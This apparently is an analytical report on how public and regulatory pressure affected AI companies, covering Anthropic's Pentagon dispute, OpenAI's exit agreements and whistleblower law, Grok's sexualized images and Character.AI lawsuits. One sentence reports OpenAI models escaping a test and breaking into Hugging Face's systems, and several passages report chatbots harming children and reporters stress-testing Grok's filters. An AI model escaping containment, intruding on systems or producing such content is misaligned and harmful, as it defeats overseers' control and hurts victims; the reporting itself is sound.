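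On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear it. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought it probably would, because the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has won back the right to sell to civilian agencies and to do other business with military contractors, but the Pentagon's own exclusion stands.

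### The price of refusing

Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. The company told Lin that if all the measures took effect, its revenue from defense contractors and related clients would fall by 50% to 100%. Its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

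Anthropic made these forecasts while arguing its own case, though the government offered no evidence against them. Lin's order also prevented most of the harm they describe. Anthropic has since said that the label has cost it billions, but the court record supports only a forecast. The government pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that the rise reflected the order's protection, which is probably part of the reason, along with strong sales of Claude.

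The government also still wanted Anthropic's product. In April, according to press reports that Lin cited, the NSA and NASA began using the company's new Mythos model. The appeals court in Washington had declined that same month to suspend the label, describing the danger to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed that harm against the need to keep judges from managing military procurement during a war.

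Anthropic got some compensation from customers. It gained users and a reputation as the more ethical company, almost as "the anti-war AI company", in Transformer's phrase, while the military kept using its technology in a war. People who switched to Claude may not have known that Anthropic already let the Pentagon use it for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, or that it had offered to drop most of its other restrictions. Because the public rewarded one refusal that made headlines, companies have only a weak incentive to keep the many limits that never reach the news.

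The two courts' rulings have different lessons for other developers. If Lin is right, Anthropic received the label for arguing its case in public, and could probably have refused quietly and lost only the contract. Companies that believe this have a reason to keep their disagreements private, which would leave users and staff with less to rally around. If the appeals court is right, refusing was enough to justify the label, even if Anthropic had kept quiet.

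Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton School's Accountable AI Lab, told Beatrice Nolan that the other developers should have stood with Anthropic instead of letting the government play them off against one another. A joint refusal would have been harder to punish, because the Pentagon would have had nobody to sign with that Friday night. Instead, OpenAI took Anthropic's place within a few hours. Anthropic could absorb the consequences because it had a popular app, investors willing to wait and a model that officials still wanted. A smaller supplier with the same objections would face the same label with far fewer of these advantages.

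## Do new promises change practice? OpenAI's exit agreements

Outsiders can't read OpenAI's Pentagon contract in full, so they must rely on the company's account of much of what it changed. OpenAI's agreements with departing employees were also secret, but hundreds of people had signed them and could tell whether the company kept its May 2024 promise to release former staff.

### How the agreements worked

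Like many startups, OpenAI gives employees much of their pay as equity, a share in the company's value that they earn in stages. Once a portion has vested, they think of it as theirs, like last month's salary.

OpenAI sent departing employees a separation letter saying that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to documents from the news site Vox quoted by the blogger Hasnain. A release of claims is a promise not to sue, but the exit agreement also had a non-disclosure clause and a non-disparagement clause, which barred people from criticizing OpenAI for life. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, wrote that even acknowledging the non-disclosure terms would violate them. People who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the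 terms, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars, according to the extract in Willison (2024).

Employers often offer extra money, as severance pay, in exchange for silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back money that people had already earned. A California employment lawyer called that "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider. The secrecy made the threat more effective. Most current employees didn't know what they would have to sign, and the public couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were content or because they were afraid to speak.

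Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign its exit agreement, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

### Six days in May 2024

Vox published Piper's report on Friday, May 17, just after several safety researchers left OpenAI. On Saturday, Sam Altman apologized on X. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop." He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have.

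Altman's apology addressed vested equity, but former employees worried about the non-disparagement clause had to contact him individually, even if they were afraid of OpenAI. On May 22, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on the apology. The next day, OpenAI announced that it would not cancel vested equity under any circumstances and would release former employees from their non-disparagement obligations.

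The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had such agreements. Those who did probably had enough bargaining power to ask for something in return, which would include some of the most senior people. Commenters guessed that the OpenAI leaders who had left to found Anthropic were among them, but nobody confirmed it. The exception may therefore have kept some of the people who knew the most silent.

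The timing is good evidence that publicity caused the release. The terms had been in place since 2019, and OpenAI withdrew them six days after the public learned of them. It made the broader concession only after the second Vox story, which fits King's finding that companies concede more often when coverage is heavy.

### What the executives knew

OpenAI said its leaders had missed a bad clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had found the problem about a month earlier, and wrote, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." If so, OpenAI knew about the clause for weeks without telling the people who had signed it.

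The leaked documents made even this account hard to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed incorporation documents dated April 10, 2023, and Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk.

Chief executives sign a lot of legal paperwork, so Altman may well have signed the founding papers of a corporate entity without noticing a clause deep inside them. Kwon has less of an excuse because the condition was the point of the letter.

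Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Markov called him "a person of low integrity" in a declaration filed in a California federal court in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor, and his declaration supported a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The episode looks bad for OpenAI even if his accusation is wrong.

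The press deserves more credit for the clause's removal if the executives had known about it for years, because only exposure would then explain the timing. If they really had just discovered it, they might have removed it without any publicity, though perhaps only for people who left later.

### Were former employees really free to speak?

OpenAI notified people individually, and outsiders had no list of who had been notified. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left about a year earlier, wrote on X that he had signed only to keep his vested equity and that OpenAI had now released him. Few others said anything publicly at first. Later that month, the online post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that the company had probably not emailed everyone.

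Former employees who were still bound might not be allowed to say so, and those who were free might not care to post about it. The post therefore invited former employees to declare publicly that they had no such obligations. It called these declarations canaries, after the birds miners used to detect gas. A declaration showed that the person making it was free, but little could be inferred about people who made none. One participant in the discussion had not heard from anyone whom OpenAI had failed to release, which is mildly reassuring.

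Former employees' statements since then are better evidence. In June 2024 Kokotajlo accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to be the first to build human-level AI, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. But he never signed, so his freedom to speak doesn't depend on the release. The court filing in Musk's case is stronger evidence because twelve former employees put their names to it. There has been no public sign that OpenAI tried to use the old terms against them. Staff who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 have also criticized it openly.

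The release did not settle whether the old agreements had been legal. In June 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, whose rules already restricted agreements that discourage employees from reporting to it. A follow-up letter dated July 1 asked the agency to enforce those rules swiftly, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said the company's practices appeared to deter people from speaking up and from collecting the rewards the law offers whistleblowers.

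OpenAI said it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process. That did not fully address the whistleblowers' complaint, because a contract without those terms can still discourage former employees from taking documents to a regulator. A lawyer for the whistleblowers said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation (*OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*). Grassley (2024) then asked OpenAI whether it had rewritten the agreements and requested copies by August 15 if it had. That was the right request, since only the new text could show what future leavers would sign.

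On the evidence so far, OpenAI did change its practice. Some former employees have confirmed their release, and others have acted as though they had been released. Nobody outside the company has shown that every eligible person received a release letter.

### Anthropic's answer

The scandal led people to ask whether other developers used similar terms. In the summer of 2024, members of the online forum LessWrong asked Anthropic, and cofounder Sam McCandlish replied there. He said that Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company was removing them, and that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so.

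McCandlish also expressed regret that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on that last point. A forum member who had seen agreements replied that they were perfectly clear and forbade people to mention the clause. McCandlish then revised the statement to say that everyone could now talk about having signed, even if a non-disclosure term had previously prevented it.

A former employee's experience supports the critic. Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, confirmed that his separation agreement included a concealed non-disparagement clause. Anthropic paid him cash to sign it and did not threaten to withhold pay he had already earned, though he had no equity at stake. In hindsight, he thought he had undervalued his freedom to speak. When he asked to be released from both the non-disparagement and non-disclosure terms, the company agreed.

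Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's, because an employee who turned down severance lost nothing they already owned. But the secrecy was similar, and Anthropic first described it inaccurately. It corrected the description only because people who knew the text of the agreements were reading what it said. Its remedy also put more of the burden on former staff than OpenAI's did, since McCandlish invited people with concerns to email the human resources department. Like OpenAI, Anthropic said it would keep honoring its mutual agreements.

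This is some evidence that a scandal at one company can change another, but the effect did not reach the whole industry. Sofia Liguori still had a lifetime non-disparagement clause when she left Google DeepMind in 2026.

### Why this promise was easier to check

OpenAI can't take back its release as easily as Google could delete its weapons pledge from a web page, because the former employees have the release in writing. If OpenAI sued one of them for criticizing it, that person could show the letter to a judge. To restore the old obligations, OpenAI would need each former employee to sign a new agreement, and it can no longer threaten to cancel their equity because it has publicly promised never to do so.

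The people OpenAI's promise protects can also tell when the company breaks it. A former employee who receives a threatening letter from OpenAI's lawyers knows at once, and now knows which reporter to contact. So does a departing employee who finds the old clause in the exit paperwork, provided they speak up before signing. By contrast, people targeted by a drone cannot tell which company's software selected them.

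The concession was also easy for OpenAI to make. The company said it had never canceled anyone's vested equity, so it lost nothing by promising not to. It did give up its former employees' silence, which was valuable, but no contract or product depended on that silence.

Promises about future agreements are weaker than releases from old ones. OpenAI could write new exit terms, and if they required secrecy, outsiders might again take years to find out. Google's promise not to enforce clauses like Liguori's is weaker still, because managers could change their minds.

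### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to make four commitments. California's SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, made parts of these commitments law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

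| What the letter asked developers to promise | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation through vested pay | No contract may stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't mention public criticism. |
| An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts | The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel and share reports with directors every quarter. |
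| Freedom to raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Nothing |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Nothing |

Under the law, once employees show that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This helps employees because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues cite an OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

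The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes several limits on the law's protections. Only employees responsible for handling critical safety incidents may report a danger that breaks no law, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that description. The danger must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Contractors and outside testers get no protection. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

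SB 53 would not have prevented most of the harm in OpenAI's exit agreements. Under it, the old terms could not legally stop covered staff from telling the attorney general about a catastrophic risk, but the law does not forbid a company from buying a former employee's public silence or keeping the agreement secret.

### Did the scandal produce the law?

OpenAI's critics influenced SB 53. *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025) describes the law's protections as a response to concerns raised by employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had introduced a broader AI safety bill in February 2024, three months before the Vox story, and the governor vetoed it that September. According to a California Assembly analysis, three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53 and Anthropic supported it, while several business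 associations opposed it or wanted amendments. The scandal probably made the whistleblower sections easier to pass, but with so many others supporting the bill, nobody can show that they would have failed without it.

The link is clearer in Congress, but as of August 2026 it had produced only proposals there. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as a reason for his AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The existing federal law that protects warnings about such dangers covers only government employees, and most private-sector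 protections apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

The European Union's rules can't be a result of the scandal. Its whistleblower directive dates from 2019 and protects people who report breaches of many EU laws and, unlike SB 53, their family members. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, but the European Parliament approved that text in March 2024, two months before Piper's report.

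OpenAI opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By then its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident is a much likelier reason for the change than a two-year-old dispute over exit agreements.

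### The three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026

The 2024 concession protects former OpenAI employees but does much less for current ones. Around the beginning of October 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. It reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the outside safety group Redwood Research (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

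The researchers say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. Korbak had been a point of contact for independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Both details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They help or advocate for whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge whether it punished the researchers for leaking secrets or only for talking to outsiders. Companies have legitimate secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder for an employee to prove that a chat was harmless.

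SB 53 may not help the three much. It protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not reports to Redwood Research. Even a member of Congress may not count as a "federal authority" under the law, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

However, all three have publicly disputed the company's account. Under the old exit terms, doing so could have cost them their vested equity. The episode became news within days, and on October 29 twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman asking him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. The Right to Warn letter had requested something similar in 2024, but OpenAI made no such promise when it released former staff from the old exit terms.

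## Public outrage or regulators? The image-generation controversies

OpenAI released its former staff from their exit terms before any regulator got involved. Governments reacted much faster when people began using Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women and children in photographs. The order of events is the best guide to whether public or government pressure changed xAI's behavior. Three other disputes over AI-made images, in which governments played a smaller part, offer a comparison.

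### How people misused Grok

xAI, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, offers Grok both as a separate app and through an account on X, Musk's social network. It launched an image-editing feature on December 29, 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). People sent the Grok account photographs of strangers with requests such as "put her in underwear", and Grok posted the altered pictures on X. xAI had already advertised a "spicy mode" for making explicit images.

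Estimates of the scale vary. According to Beatrice Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026), deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analyzed the account's output for 24 hours in early January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. The five other leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour.

The most quoted estimate, from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), is that Grok made about three million sexualized images in 11 days. CCDH used AI to help sort a sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that time, and classed 12,995 as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 images showed children. That estimate corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample,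 so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

CCDH did not look at the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of the people shown had consented. Some of the three million images may show adults who asked for pictures of themselves. The New York Times (2026) estimated more conservatively that at least 1.8 million images, or 41% of Grok's posts, sexualized women.

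### The two January changes

Complaints from users achieved little at first. Many victims said X had not answered their reports and had left the images up. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, said X took away her paid status after she spoke out. xAI answered Beatrice Nolan's request for comment with an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies."

Officials responded within days. On January 2 the French government called the content "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on January 5.

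| Date | What changed | What governments had done by then |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying subscribers could make or edit images with Grok on X. | France had condemned the images. Regulators in India, Malaysia and France had opened inquiries. The European Commission had ordered X to preserve its documents about Grok. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, had signaled that he might ban X. |
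| January 14 | The Grok account stopped editing photographs of real people into revealing clothes, even for subscribers. X also blocked new images of real people in underwear or bikinis in places where they are illegal. | Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Ofcom had opened a formal investigation. California had announced one earlier the same day. |

The paid limit was a weak concession. Starmer's spokesperson said it turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". The separate Grok app still let people generate pictures without subscribing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). xAI argued that it could identify subscribers if they broke the law. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, replied that people can easily give false details, and that they would be identified only after the harm was done.

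Some later accounts get the order of events wrong. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) presents the paid limit as a response to the Malaysian and Indonesian bans, but Indonesia blocked Grok the day after the limit and Malaysia the day after that. The bans could therefore have influenced only the January 14 measures.

### Had public anger moved the company?

The wording of X's January 14 announcement is the best evidence that regulators, and not only public outrage, influenced the company. X blocked new images of real people in underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal" (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). A company worried only about public anger would have had little reason to limit the block this way, because women in countries without such a law object to the images too. The European Commission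 also said it had taken note of the new measures before X published its statement, so X had probably told the regulator first.

Still, X applied the ban on editing photographs everywhere, even where no law required it. This suggests X may also have been worried about its reputation or its place in the app stores. Three US senators had asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok until Musk dealt with the problem.

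California deserves little credit for the January 14 measures, since a few hours is very little time to build a filter. Its investigation mattered more afterwards. On January 16 Attorney General Rob Bonta ordered xAI to stop sharing sexual deepfakes and gave it five days to confirm what it was doing, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk's AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026) reports that Bonta relied partly on a deepfake pornography law that had taken effect two weeks earlier, and that he acknowledged xAI had taken some steps.

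Public anger was the only pressure on xAI for just four days, from the launch to the French statement, and the company did not restrict the feature in that time. This suggests that anger alone had not changed the company's behavior, though four days is a short time to judge by.

However, the officials were responding to the public. Ofcom opened its case after "widespread reports" about Grok, and the two American states that sued in November drew heavily on investigative journalism. X was not going to report the problem itself. European law requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, but X's three annual reports never mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X a "low risk item".

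Ofcom's case also shows that a regulator can get a company to fix a problem that has caused no public outcry. During its investigation, Ofcom found that under some conditions unverified accounts could see pornography that X was supposed to keep from children. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X changed its system immediately when Ofcom raised the problem. The fault was not directly related to Grok, and few people had heard of it, but Ofcom found it only because the Grok scandal had led it to investigate X.

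The US government sided with X. A State Department official warned that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, and the Pentagon announced that same week that it would begin using Grok, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). X still made the January changes, which suggests it took the foreign threats seriously.

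### What testers found afterwards

X said the January 14 measures applied to Grok on its own platform. Nine Reuters reporters then tested whether the chatbot would still make sexualized images of real people (*Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and posed as people altering someone else's picture, sometimes telling Grok that the subject had not agreed or was vulnerable. In the first round, in mid-January, 45 of 55 prompts produced sexualized images.

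xAI later argued in a Dutch court that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalized for what malicious users do. Any filter will miss some clever workarounds, so the argument has some force. But the reporters had not disguised anything. Grok made pictures that its users had told it were nonconsensual.

Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that fights online sexual abuse, had brought the case. Its director said in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) that a courtroom demonstration on March 9 showed Grok could still undress people without their consent. The judge accepted that X had done some work but found it unclear whether the changes were effective, according to The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines*.

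In June, WIRED reported that Grok was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links the reporters had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). Facial analysis companies had similarly fixed the faults auditors published but done less about others.

Ofcom ran its own tests of Grok on X in February and March, but its October update gave no results from them. It also has no power over xAI, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots, as Digital Policy Alert (2026) records. The January measures similarly restricted Grok on X, which Ofcom regulates, but Virginia alleges that people could still make the images in the separate app and on Grok's website. Grok's posts on X were also the most visible part of the problem, so X may simply have fixed what the public could see.

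### Where the cases stand

Offlimits has won the toughest order so far. On March 26 the Amsterdam court banned Grok from undressing Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform as long as people could use it to make illegal images, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Three companies each face a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so the most they could pay in total under the order is €30 million. Offlimits (2026), as the winning party, interprets the ban as worldwide because Grok doesn't check where the people in the photographs live.

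Neither Ofcom nor the European Commission had fined X over the images by early December 2026. Ofcom narrowed its case to illegal content in October and had not yet issued provisional findings. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or ask a court to block a site. The Commission opened its investigation on January 26, after both of X's changes, and had not reached a decision. X is contesting a €120 million EU fine with the US Justice Department's support, but that fine concerns its blue checkmarks (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

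Individuals and states have also gone to court. Users targeted Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, after she criticized Musk, and she has asked the High Court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualized images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation and alleges that X's January statements about its safeguards were misleading. The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections and suspends offenders' accounts or reports them to the police.

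An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect this week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best remedy when the Commission has yet to enforce existing ones against X. That worry is reasonable because the duty to assess risks, in force long before xAI launched the editing feature, did not prevent any of this.

### Google's pause on pictures of people

Google's Gemini chatbot had been generating pictures of people for about three weeks when, around February 20, 2024, users began sharing its mistakes. It had depicted Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of various races. It also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Many critics were conservatives who thought Google had built its politics into the product, and Musk was among the loudest.

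Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people on February 22. The next day its senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, wrote in a blog post that Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended.

No law forbids inaccurate pictures of history, so public embarrassment was enough to make Google pause Gemini's generation of pictures of people. Investors did not force the decision either, since Alphabet's shares fell by about 4% on February 26, four days after the pause. Anyone could verify the pause by asking Gemini for a picture of a person.

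Demis Hassabis said the feature would be back within weeks, but Google only began restoring it six months later, in late August 2024, at first for paying subscribers using English. The new version refused to make realistic pictures of identifiable people or any pictures of children. By August 2025 Gemini could also edit photographs of people that users uploaded. Google had promised only to pause the feature while repairing it, so restoring it was not a reversal.

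### Sora's rules on characters and faces

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on September 30, 2025. Living people had to agree before others could use their faces, but users could put copyrighted characters in videos unless the copyright owners objected. Videos of famous cartoon characters soon filled the app. On October 3, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would give copyright owners more control, under a rule closer to the one for faces.

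Disney and Universal had sued Midjourney, another image generator, for copyright infringement that June, and could have sued OpenAI too without a new law or a regulator.

The rule for faces did not always work. Users made videos imitating the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission, and he complained to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On October 20, Cranston, the union, several talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI said it had strengthened its safeguards. The company also backed the NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress that would give people rights over digital copies of themselves.

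The consent rule did not cover people who had died. In mid-October, OpenAI stopped allowing videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate objected to disrespectful ones, and it let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same treatment.

In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora. Three months later OpenAI announced that it would close the app. The company was concentrating on other products, and video takes a lot of computing power, so the closure is poor evidence that the critics had succeeded. Because of the closure, nobody can find out whether the October safeguards would have lasted.

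### Meta's Muse Image

In July 2026 Meta released Muse Image, an image generator inside its AI assistant. One feature let users ask for pictures based on any public Instagram account, unless the account's owner had opted out. Users posted instructions for opting out, and SAG-AFTRA urged its members to change their settings. On July 10, less than a week after the launch, Meta said the feature had "missed the mark" and was "no longer available" (Veiga, 2026, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*).

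Meta told TechCrunch that it had paused the feature to refine it and would then decide whether to reintroduce it, according to Lacsina in *Meta removes controversial Instagram AI feature after user backlash*. Some users had also worried that Meta might train its models on their photographs, and removing the feature does not resolve that concern. Muse Image itself is still available.

### Why the responses differed

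| Product | Time from launch to change | What the company gave up | Main complainants | Legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 11 days to the paid limit, 16 to the block | Some uses, with many failures | Victims, researchers and governments | National bans and investigations |
| Gemini | About three weeks, but two days after the pictures spread | All pictures of people, for six months | Users and commentators | None to speak of |
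| Sora | 3 days for characters, 20 for faces | Characters by default | Studios, estates and the actors' union | Copyright lawsuits |
| Muse Image | Less than a week | The Instagram feature, perhaps temporarily | Users and the actors' union | General scrutiny of privacy |

How hard each fix was explains most of this. Google and Meta could each switch off a new feature and keep the rest of the product, which is quick to do and easy for outsiders to check. xAI and OpenAI wanted to keep the feature and filter out its worst uses, which is much harder. Vergnolle, citing press accounts of internal documents, reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

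xAI also had more to lose by giving in, because permissiveness was part of what it was selling. Virginia alleges that it removed standard safeguards to push a lagging product to tens of millions of new users, and that the paid limit merely made the abuse profitable. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a *Le Monde* report that Vergnolle cites. Neither allegation has been proved. But if notoriety brings in users, bad publicity does not have its usual effect, and critics need some other form of leverage.

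Whether complainants are organized seems to affect who gets protection more than how fast a company acts. Google acted within two days although its critics were not organized. King's estate got only the videos of King stopped, and Cranston had a union and agents to negotiate for him. Most of the women undressed in Grok's images had no such representation, and X did not answer many of their reports. Offlimits eventually won protection for Dutch residents, but it had to go to court.

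xAI faced the most legal pressure and made the least complete change, but this is weak evidence that legal pressure doesn't work. Governments tend to step in when the harm is serious and the company resists, so they tend to get the hardest cases. xAI tightened its rules for Grok only after officials had threatened the company. Both January changes came while officials were still deciding what to do, and neither Ofcom nor the Commission has announced a new restriction on Grok since.

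## Does pressure push toward safety? The chatbot scandals

Nearly everyone who campaigned over Grok's images wanted xAI to restrict the tool. People are more divided over the chatbots they talk to every day. Parents of children who died have sued to get these chatbots restricted, while users have protested when a company made a chatbot colder or took it away. A company that gives in to public pressure may therefore make its product safer or less safe, depending on who complained loudest.

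Almost nobody defended Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users coaxed into posting racist messages in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day and apologized in a blog post, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. A week after the launch, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during testing and shut it down again after it tweeted about drugs. Microsoft could easily withdraw Tay for good because it was an experiment that earned nothing and nobody depended on it. By 2024, chatbots had millions of regular users, some of whom confided in them every day.

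### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people create and chat with invented characters, many of them modeled on celebrities or cartoon figures. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after a long romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and other families followed. Beatrice Nolan's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025) describes a suit by two Texas families, who alleged that a chatbot had suggested to a child that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

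Character.AI announced its first restrictions, meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, on the day Garcia sued, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It can't have designed them that day, so it was probably preparing for the suit or the resulting publicity.

An outside test suggests that these restrictions did not work well. In September 2025 ParentsTogether Action (2025), an American advocacy group, published conversations its researchers had held using accounts registered to children. A character presented as a 34-year-old teacher confessed romantic feelings to a supposed 12-year-old. Another told a supposed child to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication and explained how to hide this from their parents. The group logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health and 44 of racism or hate speech. Because the researchers were looking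 for harmful responses, the counts can't show how often an ordinary child would encounter them. But the teacher character's behavior was close to what the company had set out to stop eleven months earlier.

Reporters got individual characters removed. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found one modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had had more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI took down several of the characters the bureau flagged. Other journalists had found imitations of two dead British teenagers and of Setzer. Users could create new characters much faster than reporters could find bad ones, so removing them one at a time did little to protect other children.

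Disney got a better response than the reporters did. In September 2025 it demanded that Character.AI remove chatbots based on Disney characters, and the company removed them. Garcia had by then been in court for almost a year. Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence in their incident database that organizations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do.

### The ban on open-ended chat for minors

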